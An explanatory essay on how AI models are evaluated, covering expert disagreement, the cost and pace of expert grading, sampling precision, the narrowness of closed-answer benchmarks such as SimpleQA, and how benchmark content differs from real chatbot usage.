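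If disagreement is information, a contested item has no single gold label, and evaluators should report how the experts split. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) called for evaluations to account for such splits, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does so by scoring models separately on items where people agree and items where they don't. Suppose a panel of doctors is unanimous on 60 replies and divided on 40, and two model graders each match the majority on 80 of the 100. The first grader misses only divided replies, while the second misses 8 divided replies and 12 unanimous ones. Reporting only the 80% score would leave out that the second grader contradicted the whole panel 12 times.

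Evaluators can keep each expert's mark without deciding which view is right, and can still compute a majority later. If they keep only the majority, the individual marks are lost. This matters most for safety. If one doctor in three marks a reply as dangerous, a majority vote removes the warning, even though that doctor may have spotted a drug interaction the others missed. Jafari and colleagues recommend sending such cases for closer human review. HealthBench needs some rule of this kind anyway, because 94% of its cases have exactly two graders, so there is no majority when they disagree.

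## What does expert grading cost, and how long does it take?

Asking five doctors instead of one makes a label more reliable, but it multiplies the cost of the experts' time, which is the most expensive part of an evaluation. This matters more if evaluators need the experts every time they test a new model than if they need them only once.

One-off costs include recruiting experts, writing questions with their keys or rubrics, and having other experts review them. The recurring cost is the time experts spend on each new model's answers. If the one-off work takes F hours and grading one model takes R hours, testing m models takes:

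expert hours = F + m × R

An answer key has no recurring cost (R = 0). Expert scores and comparative judgement can have a small fixed cost (F) but a large recurring cost. Rubrics have a large fixed cost, and their recurring cost depends on who applies them.

Sharma and colleagues report over 2,800 hours of human labour for ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 prompts and a little over an hour per criterion. Three people worked on each prompt, which may explain why a one-sentence criterion took so long. Models apply the criteria, so the human labour is spread across every model tested, at about 280 hours each for ten models and 28 hours each for a hundred.

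### Nearly 2,000 comparisons for one model

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, takes a lot of money and time. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly computer-based work, from nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. To write tasks, experts needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants passed, and those who did averaged 14 years' experience.

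Each expert turned real work into a task with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set received an average of five human reviews, or about 6,600 in all. The finished pieces represent more than 9,000 hours of labour, about seven hours each, though experts could draw on work they had already done.

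For grading, Patwardhan and colleagues used a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Experts from each task's occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices in detail. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included its name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

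Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did all 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. Grading each comparison separately would take about 2,000 hours per model and nearly 14,000 hours for the seven models in the study, five times the labour that went into ResearchRubrics.

Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, about a quarter of the time needed to do the task from scratch. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the experts, but if an expert reviews its work and redoes whatever falls short, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

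Ranking several pieces of work together would lower the total, because the expert reads the request, the files and the human's work only once. Suppose the request and files take 20 minutes to read and each piece of work takes another 20. Comparing one model's attempt with the human's work then takes 60 minutes, so three separate comparisons take three hours. Ranking all three attempts with the human's work takes 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 minutes, which would cut the 2,000 hours to about 1,100. GDPval's experts could rank more than two pieces at once, so the real total may have been below 2,000. But if a model comes out after the experts have finished ranking, someone has to read the request and files again to compare its work.

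The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* worked much faster than the experts in GDPval, making 3,069 judgements in about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes each. They read text instead of opening spreadsheets and slides, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on a task, which involved three judgements. Each task used the same three answers throughout, so by the third comparison the lawyers had already read both answers. The difference from GDPval is therefore partly due to a choice about how carefully experts should look, and experts may miss mistakes in five minutes that they would find in an hour.

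### What an hour costs

Patwardhan and colleagues value a first grading at $86, or about $47 an hour, based on the median US wage for each occupation. They say this probably understates what graders with this much experience cost.

Recruiters offer lawyers up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed-matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train and evaluate models, paid $95 an hour on average and up to $375 for radiologists, Bethan Staton reported in a *Financial Times* profile.

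The customer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's finances. At that ratio, an expert who earns $95 costs the customer about $143.

| Hourly rate | What it represents | Grading one model on GDPval (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $47 | Median wages in the 44 occupations | $94,000 |
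| $95 | Average pay at Mercor | $190,000 |
| $143 | The same expert, including Mercor's share | $285,000 |
| $400 | Highest advertised rate for attorneys | $800,000 |

The last row is an upper limit, because few of the occupations in GDPval pay as much as law. Billing rates can make grading look even more expensive. *JudgmentBench* values its 242 hours at $242,000 by assuming $1,000 an hour, a rate a law firm might charge a client. At $400 an hour, the same time costs about $97,000. The researchers may well have spent less, since 11 of the 51 lawyers contributed through their firms' pro bono programmes.

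Pay also varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, these ranged from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, from $20 to $141 for law, and from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting. Some of this variation arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, one platform advertised $300 for law, medicine and finance while another advertised $24. "Graded by lawyers" could describe graders at either end of that range, so evaluators should also report their graders' experience.

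Written answers cost similar amounts per hour. The Information reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult research questions. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost about $200. OpenAI used these answers for training. An evaluator who needs reference answers has to buy the same kind of work, but only once per question.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

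Many people are willing to do this work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor had around 30,000 paid workers in February, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, some of whom write rubrics. On Prolific, a British platform, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs and people with new advanced degrees who can't find work.

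Mercor says it pays its experts $4 million a day. At $95 an hour, one day's pay covers about 42,000 hours, enough to grade 21 models on GDPval. The total supply of labour is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is harder to find three qualified people in each of 44 occupations, especially if nine out of ten applicants don't meet the standard.

Most of the money comes from a few companies. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. This revenue includes training data as well as evaluation, so spending on grading alone is lower. For these companies, $285,000 to grade a new model is a minor expense, but it could use up most of a university group's budget. Independent evaluators may therefore have to use fewer experts or rely on volunteers,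 as *JudgmentBench* partly did.

When one company supplies both training data and evaluations, the results may also be less independent. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million in new funding for work that includes both (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He writes that AI labs and other businesses draw on the same expert network and evaluation methods. If experts train a model to suit their preferences and then grade it, they will probably like its answers more than other experts would. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the supplier to exclude anyone who helped train the model.

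### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons an evaluator needs depends on how precise the result has to be. If a model's true win rate is p and experts make n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 0.5. Solving for n at that point gives n = 0.96 / margin², with the margin written as a fraction.

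| Margin of error | Independent comparisons | Cost at one hour each and $95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | $9,200 |
| 5 points | 385 | $37,000 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | $228,000 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | $912,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons. Measuring the gap between two models' win rates is harder than measuring one model's win rate. If each win rate has a margin of 5 points, the gap has a margin of about 7, although testing both models on the same tasks usually narrows it.

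By this formula, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons would give a margin of 2.2 points. But they aren't independent, because each task supplies nine of them. If a task needs a file format that the model handles badly, the model will probably lose all nine comparisons, and the last eight add very little information. The usual correction divides n by a factor that grows with k, the number of grades per task, and ρ, the correlation between two grades of the same task:

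effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

GDPval's 71% agreement implies that two grades of the same piece of work correlate at about 0.4, if models win about half of the comparisons. Grades of different attempts at the same task should be less correlated, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the average correlation overall. The effective number of grades is then 1,980 / 3.4 = 582, and the margin of error is about 4 points.

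Adding more grades per task would barely reduce the margin of error. Even with unlimited grades on each of the 220 tasks, it would fall only to 3.6 points, whereas doubling the number of tasks, with nine grades each, would bring it down to 2.9. OpenAI already had 1,320 tasks, and one comparison on each would have given a margin of about 2.7 points with a third fewer comparisons than grading the 220 tasks nine times each. Using the smaller set was therefore an inefficient use of expert time for measuring a win rate, but it had other advantages. Repeated grades show how far experts agree, and OpenAI could publish the 220 tasks while keeping the rest private.

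The choice is harder when new tasks don't exist yet, because someone has to write and review them. Suppose that a task takes c hours to create, that a comparison takes g hours, and that the evaluator plans to test m models. For a given level of precision, the cheapest number of grades per task is:

k = √( c / (m × g) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

If each task takes 28 hours, as in ResearchRubrics, each comparison takes one hour and the correlation is 0.3, the formula gives about eight grades per task for a test of one model, close to GDPval's nine, and three for a test of seven models. An evaluator who expects to reuse a test should therefore spend more of the budget on writing tasks and less on grading each one repeatedly.

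Results for subgroups are much less certain than the headline figure. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates by occupation, but each is based on only five tasks, so with the same correlation the margin for one occupation is roughly 27 points. A model that wins 40% of comparisons in accounting and 60% in nursing could be equally good at both.

### Grading against the calendar

One person working full time would need about 50 weeks to grade a model on GDPval. With three experts in each of the 44 occupations, each expert would make 15 comparisons, which takes about two working days. But many experts do this work in their spare time. Staton's figures for Mercor, about $2 million a day for 30,000 people at $95 an hour, imply an average of 42 minutes per person per day. At that pace, 15 comparisons would take three weeks.

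Expert grading was too slow to keep up with model releases in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. An evaluator who started grading Fable 5.2 on release day would still have been waiting for results when the other two models came out. Grading all four Google DeepMind models would have taken about 8,000 hours and cost $760,000 at $95 an hour.

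Expert-graded results tend to describe models that already have newer successors, as all seven models in the GDPval paper do. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval expensive to build and run, so they offer an automated grader, though they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

### How gold labels expire

An expert's grade for a reply is of little practical use once people stop using the model that wrote the reply, even though the grade may stay correct for years. Answer keys and rubrics stay useful longer, until the best models score close to the maximum.

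Patwardhan and colleagues argue that a win rate has no upper limit of this kind, because evaluators can replace the human's work with a stronger model's. This keeps the test difficult, but experts then have to compare every model with the new baseline, including models they have already graded. Disagreement between experts keeps measured win rates below 100%. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's in 23% of their ratings.

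The human baseline is also becoming outdated. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with experts working alone and experts using AI on the same 220 tasks. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts using AI about half as often as it did those working alone, and the experts using AI took about 23% less time. A small model judged the work, and human experts agreed with only 23 of the 32 verdicts they checked, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though better tools should help people produce better work. A claim that a model "matches experts" needs a date and a description of the experts' tools, because the 2025 baseline will represent fewer and fewer working professionals.

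Labels can also become wrong because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, answers to research questions often depend on sources that change. If a court struck down one of the American laws listed in their social media rubric, a report that described it as still in force might earn the points anyway.

Finding outdated criteria may take longer than fixing them. If 5% of ResearchRubrics' 2,593 criteria went out of date each year, rewriting them would take about 140 hours, at a little over an hour each. But someone would first have to check all 2,593, which would take more than 430 hours at ten minutes each. A test on mathematics would need far less upkeep than one on tax law or drug safety.

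Experts who grade answers directly can use their current knowledge, so they have no list to maintain. But if medical advice changes between two rounds of grading, doctors may mark the same reply as safe in one round and unsafe in the next, and the two sets of scores are no longer comparable. Evaluators can detect this by including some old replies in each new round, which takes a little more expert time.

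## Which queries are left out when every question needs a clear answer?

Evaluators have practical reasons to prefer questions with short, unchanging answers that experts agree on, because these are easier to grade and need almost no upkeep. But these preferences leave out queries people send to chatbots whose answers are long, change over time or divide experts.

Suppose the engineering student with the headache sends a chatbot seven messages in a week, and an evaluator wants to turn them into test questions. The evaluator keeps a message only if the question writer can know the right answer, the wording is unambiguous, the answer is short and stable, experts agree on the answer, and the question is hard for current models.

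| Message | What the evaluator does with it |
|---|---|
| "Should I switch from civil to mechanical engineering?" | Drops it, because nobody knows the right answer |
| "My head really hurts, what should I do?" | Drops it, because the wording leaves out how the pain began |
| "Write an email asking my professor for an extension" | Drops it, because many different emails would do |
| "Is the number 12 bus running today?" | Drops it, because the answer changes |
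| "Is a glass of wine a day bad for me?" | Drops it, because experts may disagree |
| "How many centimetres are in an inch?" | Drops it, because current models get it right |
| "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" | Keeps it |

The last message is a real test question (the answer is Michio Sugeno), and it is probably the one a student is least likely to send. I made up the other six, so the proportions mean nothing. The five filters, though, closely match rules that benchmark makers have published.

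### SimpleQA's rules

The award question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI built to test whether models get facts right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) required every question to have "a single, indisputable answer". A writer couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. The question had to ask which city or which company. A question about a television character's partner had to name the season, since later episodes could change the answer.

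A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second person thought the answer was open to dispute or might change. Questions also had to be difficult, so writers looked at replies from four OpenAI models and had to start again unless at least one reply was wrong.

These rules make grading very reliable. A model grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with two grades. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are flawed. One asked when an exhibition had displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it had done so in two different years.

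The rules also influence which questions people write. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and almost a quarter are people's names. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report that SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and they suspect the writers' incentives were the cause. That seems likely, because someone who needs indisputable questions that a model will get wrong can work down a list of small towns. Under rules like these, nobody writes requests for advice, so there are none to remove.

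Even strict rules leave some answers in dispute. Haas and colleagues removed duplicates, balanced the topics and favoured hard questions, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these, or 12%, mostly because sources disagreed on the answer. That is far higher than Wei and colleagues' 3%, partly because a conflict between sources doesn't always mean the answer key is wrong, and partly because Haas and colleagues had favoured hard questions. Cleaning up the answers made the test easier, so they also removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly. This lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6.

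### Starting from real queries

Evaluators can start with questions that people have really asked, but they apply the same filters. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected questions that reflect the interests of many users for one part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard. One question was "kevin abstract hometown". They used a language model to keep only questions about a single fact with one short, stable answer. They also required a Wikipedia page that supported the answer, and annotators rejected disputed topics.

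Popular topics tend to be easy, so Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent eligible topics. They then kept only questions that five openly available models all failed to answer. The remaining 2,104 questions are things people want to know, which makes them better than the questions about Colombian towns, but they are still a small and unusually difficult part of what people ask.

*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use browsers, files and phones. It started with questions from forums and social media and excluded those that needed only knowledge or a simple search. The remaining 1,112 cases were the basis for 374 tasks. Most of the original questions were open-ended. Rather than drop them all, annotators rewrote questions until each had a fixed answer that a program could check by comparing strings.

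Li and colleagues check that a rewritten task still resembles the original by comparing the abilities and software each requires. If more than half don't match, annotators rebuild the task. A rewritten task can pass this check and still lose what the user wanted. For example, a student might ask where to spend a cheap weekend, and an annotator might turn this into a question about which of three listed hotels had the lowest price on a given date. Both versions involve browsing and comparing prices, but the new one no longer tests whether the agent can suggest a trip the student would enjoy.

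Existing exams also shrink when their questions must make sense without answer options. Chandak and colleagues asked annotators which multiple-choice questions were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. More than half failed. The remaining questions were more concentrated in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where unique answers are more common. An evaluator who applied this filter to a general exam would unintentionally make it more technical.

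A query doesn't always need a short answer to get a clear grade. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends checking the outcome rather than the approach, drawing on Terminal Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks. Thousands of different programs might sort a file correctly, and one automatic test can accept them all. This makes cheap grading possible for many coding requests. It doesn't help with the email to the professor, because no program can check whether the professor will find it polite. *LiveBench* (2024), another automatically graded test, has the same limit and gives "write a travel guide to Hawaii" as a request for which it is hard to define a correct answer.

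These filters are still standard. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing in Korean, requires a single short answer that stays the same over time. The filters are more surprising in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November, because it consists of tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It leaves out image generation to keep the answers objectively gradable, and it includes a prompt only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

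A test needs some hard questions, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them. But a test made up of questions that models got wrong can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model when SimpleQA came out, answered 38% of the test's questions correctly. Someone who asked it everyday factual questions would probably have seen far fewer mistakes.

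### How far off a closed test can be

Let C be a model's average quality on the closed questions people ask, and O its average quality on their open-ended queries, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If w is the share of closed questions in the usage distribution, then:

overall quality = w × C + (1 − w) × O

A test of closed questions measures only C, at best. Subtracting overall quality from C gives the error:

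error = (1 − w) × (C − O)

The error grows with the share of open-ended queries and with the gap between the model's scores on closed and open-ended questions. It is zero if people ask only closed questions or if the model is equally good at both kinds.

Suppose w, the weight on closed questions, is 0.3. Model A scores 90 on closed questions and 60 on open-ended queries, while model B scores 85 and 70. A scores 5 points higher on closed questions, but its overall score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69, which is 5.5 points lower than B's 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 70 = 74.5.

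| Share of closed questions (w) | Model A overall | Model B overall | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.0 | 83.5 | A |
| 67% | 80.0 | 80.0 | Equal |
| 50% | 75.0 | 77.5 | B |
| 30% | 69.0 | 74.5 | B |
| 10% | 63.0 | 71.5 | B |

Model A is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of a user's queries are closed. A quiz company that mostly wants facts could therefore be right to choose A, while a law firm that mostly wants drafts could be right to choose the other model.

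When 30% of queries are closed, the closed test ranks the wrong model first because it overstates A's overall score by 21 points and B's by only 10.5. If B scored 55 on open-ended queries instead of 70, the test would overstate both scores by 21 points, and A would lead by 5 points both on the test and overall. A closed test can therefore overstate every model's quality and still rank the models correctly, as long as the gap between closed and open quality is about the same for each.

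The difficulty filter adds another error, because a test of unusually hard questions doesn't measure C either. A model's score can be well below its quality on ordinary closed questions, and even below its overall quality.

### Why reweighting doesn't help

If a test contains too much history and too little medicine, evaluators can multiply the score in each category by that category's share of real use and add up the results. Pollsters make a similar correction when they reach too few young people and count each young person's answer more heavily. But this weighting only works if every category has at least some questions.

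In the example, model A's closed-test score contributes 0.3 × 90 = 27 points to its overall quality. The open-ended part could add anything from 0 to 70 points, so A's overall quality is between 27 and 97. B's is between 25.5 and 95.5. Weighting the closed questions differently doesn't narrow either range, because those questions contain no information about open-ended quality, O. To narrow the ranges, an evaluator has to grade some open-ended replies or assume that open-ended quality can be predicted from closed quality.

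*MixEval* comes closest to repairing closed tests by reweighting. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) found about two million queries in a web crawl. They matched web queries with the most similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks, all with answer keys, to build a test of 4,000 questions. They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which turn text into numbers that reflect its meaning. In their own analysis, these mostly grouped queries by topic. The student's message about his headache would therefore probably be matched with an exam question about headaches. This makes the mix of topics more realistic, but the test still doesn't measure whether a model can give the advice he wanted.

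Even so, the rankings from MixEval's harder version had a correlation of 0.96 with those from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own queries. This is good evidence that models that do better on questions with clear answers also tend to do better on open-ended ones. It is weaker evidence about which of two closely matched models is better, because rankings with a correlation this high can still put similar models in the wrong order. Ni and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena's users ask more technical questions than people on the web do, so matching their votes isn't quite the same as matching everyday users' preferences.

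A test can also have gaps within a subject it appears to cover. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for finding questions relevant to a particular use in more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the tool found far fewer relevant examples. A high score for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python, and giving the Python questions more weight wouldn't show how well a model programs in Go.

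The tool's top 20 results were relevant 89% of the time for broad topics such as law, but only 56% of the time for concrete applications based on real use, such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest few benchmark questions fit such specific requests. Some of the difference may come from the search tool, since specific requests are also harder to match.

### The case for narrow tests

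Wei and colleagues write that they chose short questions because this makes factuality much easier to measure. They leave open whether models that do well on these questions also write accurate long replies. The choice is reasonable, because a narrow test that measures one thing well can be more useful than a broad one whose scores depend on who grades it.

Closed tests are reproducible. Two laboratories that run SimpleQA on the same model with the same settings should get nearly the same score, while two panels of doctors might not. Closed tests are also cheap. SimpleQA has a margin of error of about 1.5 points and needs no expert grading, while GDPval has a margin of about 4 points after 2,000 hours of it. Ni and colleagues estimate that even at five cents a vote, collecting enough votes to rank one model on Chatbot Arena would cost about $2,936.

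Low costs also make it practical to replace questions before models can memorise them. LiveBench's makers change about a sixth of the questions every month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance. A team that needed experts to write rubrics for each new question would struggle to replace questions that often.

Perhaps most importantly, grades on closed questions are hard to dispute. If a company contests its model's grade on a question about who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, anyone can look up the winner. Outsiders can't settle a complaint that a doctor marked the model unfairly so easily, and have to trust either the company or the doctor.

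Requiring a clear answer to every question makes individual marks more reliable than rankings. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and didn't attempt the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher if only correct answers count. Wei and colleagues suggest also subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, Claude scores −7.2 and GPT-4o scores −22.6. Claude ranks higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.38 points. People can agree on the mark for every answer and still disagree about which model is better, because a wrong answer matters more to a doctor than to someone doing a crossword.

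### What benchmarks claim to measure

A narrow test misleads people mainly when it is named or presented as a test of something broader. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark makers justify their claims. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, recording what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers chose the questions and how they scored the answers.

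Benchmark makers defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often because they concerned broad ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks stated a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity.

Judging by how the benchmarks were scored, the preference for clear answers is common. Exact matching played some part in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Model graders appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from sources that were easy to obtain.

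Convenient sources of test questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones. The questions are clear and have correct answers, but they were not chosen to represent the calculations people need.

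The percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two of them independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.52 after correcting for chance. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. It therefore misses HealthBench and GDPval, whose makers paid experts to cover the kinds of request that can't be graded with an answer key.

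## How does everyday use differ from what is tested, and does it change the verdict?

The coverage formula in the previous section depends on the share of real queries that are closed questions, which no benchmark can provide. The companies that run chatbots have the best data on this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish summaries of theirs, and a few outside researchers have collected conversations independently.

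### What people ask

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a language model to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, by whether they were for work, and by what the user wanted. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages. The model labelled each message using the previous ten as context, which is enough to interpret "now make it shorter" but not to tell whether the sender is a nurse or a student.

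Three topics made up nearly 80% of messages. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, accounted for 28.3%. Writing accounted for 28.1%, and more than half of that was editing or translating text the user had supplied. Seeking information, the closest match to a web search, accounted for 21.3%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%.

As a rough estimate from these figures, closed questions probably make up less than a third of messages. They are most likely to fall under seeking information, tutoring (10.2%) and technical help (5.1%), which add up to about 37%. Many messages in those categories, however, ask for recipes, product recommendations or patient explanations, which can't be graded against an answer key. Other categories contain some closed questions, such as the safe dose of a painkiller, but probably too few to offset these. In the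 previous section's example, the model that did worse on the closed test was the better choice whenever the share of closed questions was below two-thirds.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by intent into asking, doing and expressing. In asking messages, the user wants information or advice ("My head really hurts, what should I do?"). In doing messages, the user wants a finished product ("Write an email asking my professor for an extension"). "I'm so fed up with this course" is an example of expressing. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%.

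The study covers only consumer accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) keeps the figures up to date but also leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. This matters to an employer choosing a model because, in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people were more than twice as likely to want a finished product when they used ChatGPT for work as when they used it for anything else.

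Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, classified conversations with Claude by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for more emotional support, medical information and investment advice. An evaluator who sampled queries only on weekdays would get too few of these requests.

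Outsiders can't check either company's classification, because neither company releases the conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Sorting the conversations without fixed categories also revealed uses that OpenAI's categories don't show, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and translation between Urdu and English. The donors all did paid online tasks and two-thirds were men, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries.

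For the rest of their analysis, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories so that they could compare their figures with the companies'. They warn that these categories reflect what a company considers important. "Practical guidance", for example, doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice.

### Which chat logs to trust

Researchers who need the text of real queries often use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its makers offered people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to record what they typed. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to the 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and compared the results with OpenAI's more recent worldwide data.

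| Conversations | Work-related | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT worldwide, 2025 study | about 30% | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| ChatGPT worldwide, later OpenAI data | 37% | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| WildChat, Australia, 2023 to 2025 | 61% | 14% | 75% | 11% |

Most of the gap in work-related use probably comes from WildChat itself, although Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT more for getting tasks done. When they labelled WildChat samples from other countries, the work-related share was above OpenAI's worldwide 37% in each: 41% for the UK, 51% for the United States, 53% for Canada and 84% for China.

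Other features of the Australian data suggest an unusual group of users. Persian, which few Australians speak, accounted for 11.3% of the conversations. Self-expression was generally below 10% of conversations until late 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. A few heavy users, or people whose internet connection only appears to be in Australia, could produce figures like these.

Researchers disagree about how public logs are biased. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they overrepresent technical users, while Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says they lean towards casual use. Both could be right, because a log could be more technical than ChatGPT's traffic and more casual than Claude's. Claude's users are unusually technical. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. An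 evaluator should therefore choose a log whose users resemble the people who will use the model.

### What benchmarks contain

Benchmarks can be sorted into the same kinds of categories as conversations. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks with the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. It found at least one benchmark for each of 24 activities and none for the other 17, which were physical and managerial. The lack of benchmarks for physical activities matters little when testing chatbots, but the managerial gap matters more because managers do ask chatbots for help.

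Even the activities with some coverage have less than the counts suggest. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, and only the two HealthBench entries consist of health conversations. "Developing objectives and strategies" has two benchmarks, a version of GDPval and the US bar exam.

A benchmark can also cover the right subject but ask different kinds of questions from those users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with what people asked chatbots about the climate in WildChat and a similar log. The benchmarks concentrated on science and fact lookup, while users more often wanted knowledge they could apply, in a structured explanation. Users wanted much the same from chatbots as from other people, so this demand is unlikely to be a passing habit of early chatbot users.

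Real conversations also tend to be longer. SimpleQA, MMLU and GDPval all grade a response to a single request. Anthropic found that when people got Claude to write a blog post or article in a chat, the median conversation took 13 rounds. Grading only the first draft would not show whether the model followed the next 12 instructions or lost track of the first one.

The most detailed comparison is in programming. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding tests, gives a model a bug report or feature request from GitHub, where programmers share code, and runs automatic tests on the resulting change. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these problems with 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only what was broken or what feature they wanted, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark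 problems were that sparse. The rest included more information, such as the behaviour the programmer expected or the steps that trigger the bug.

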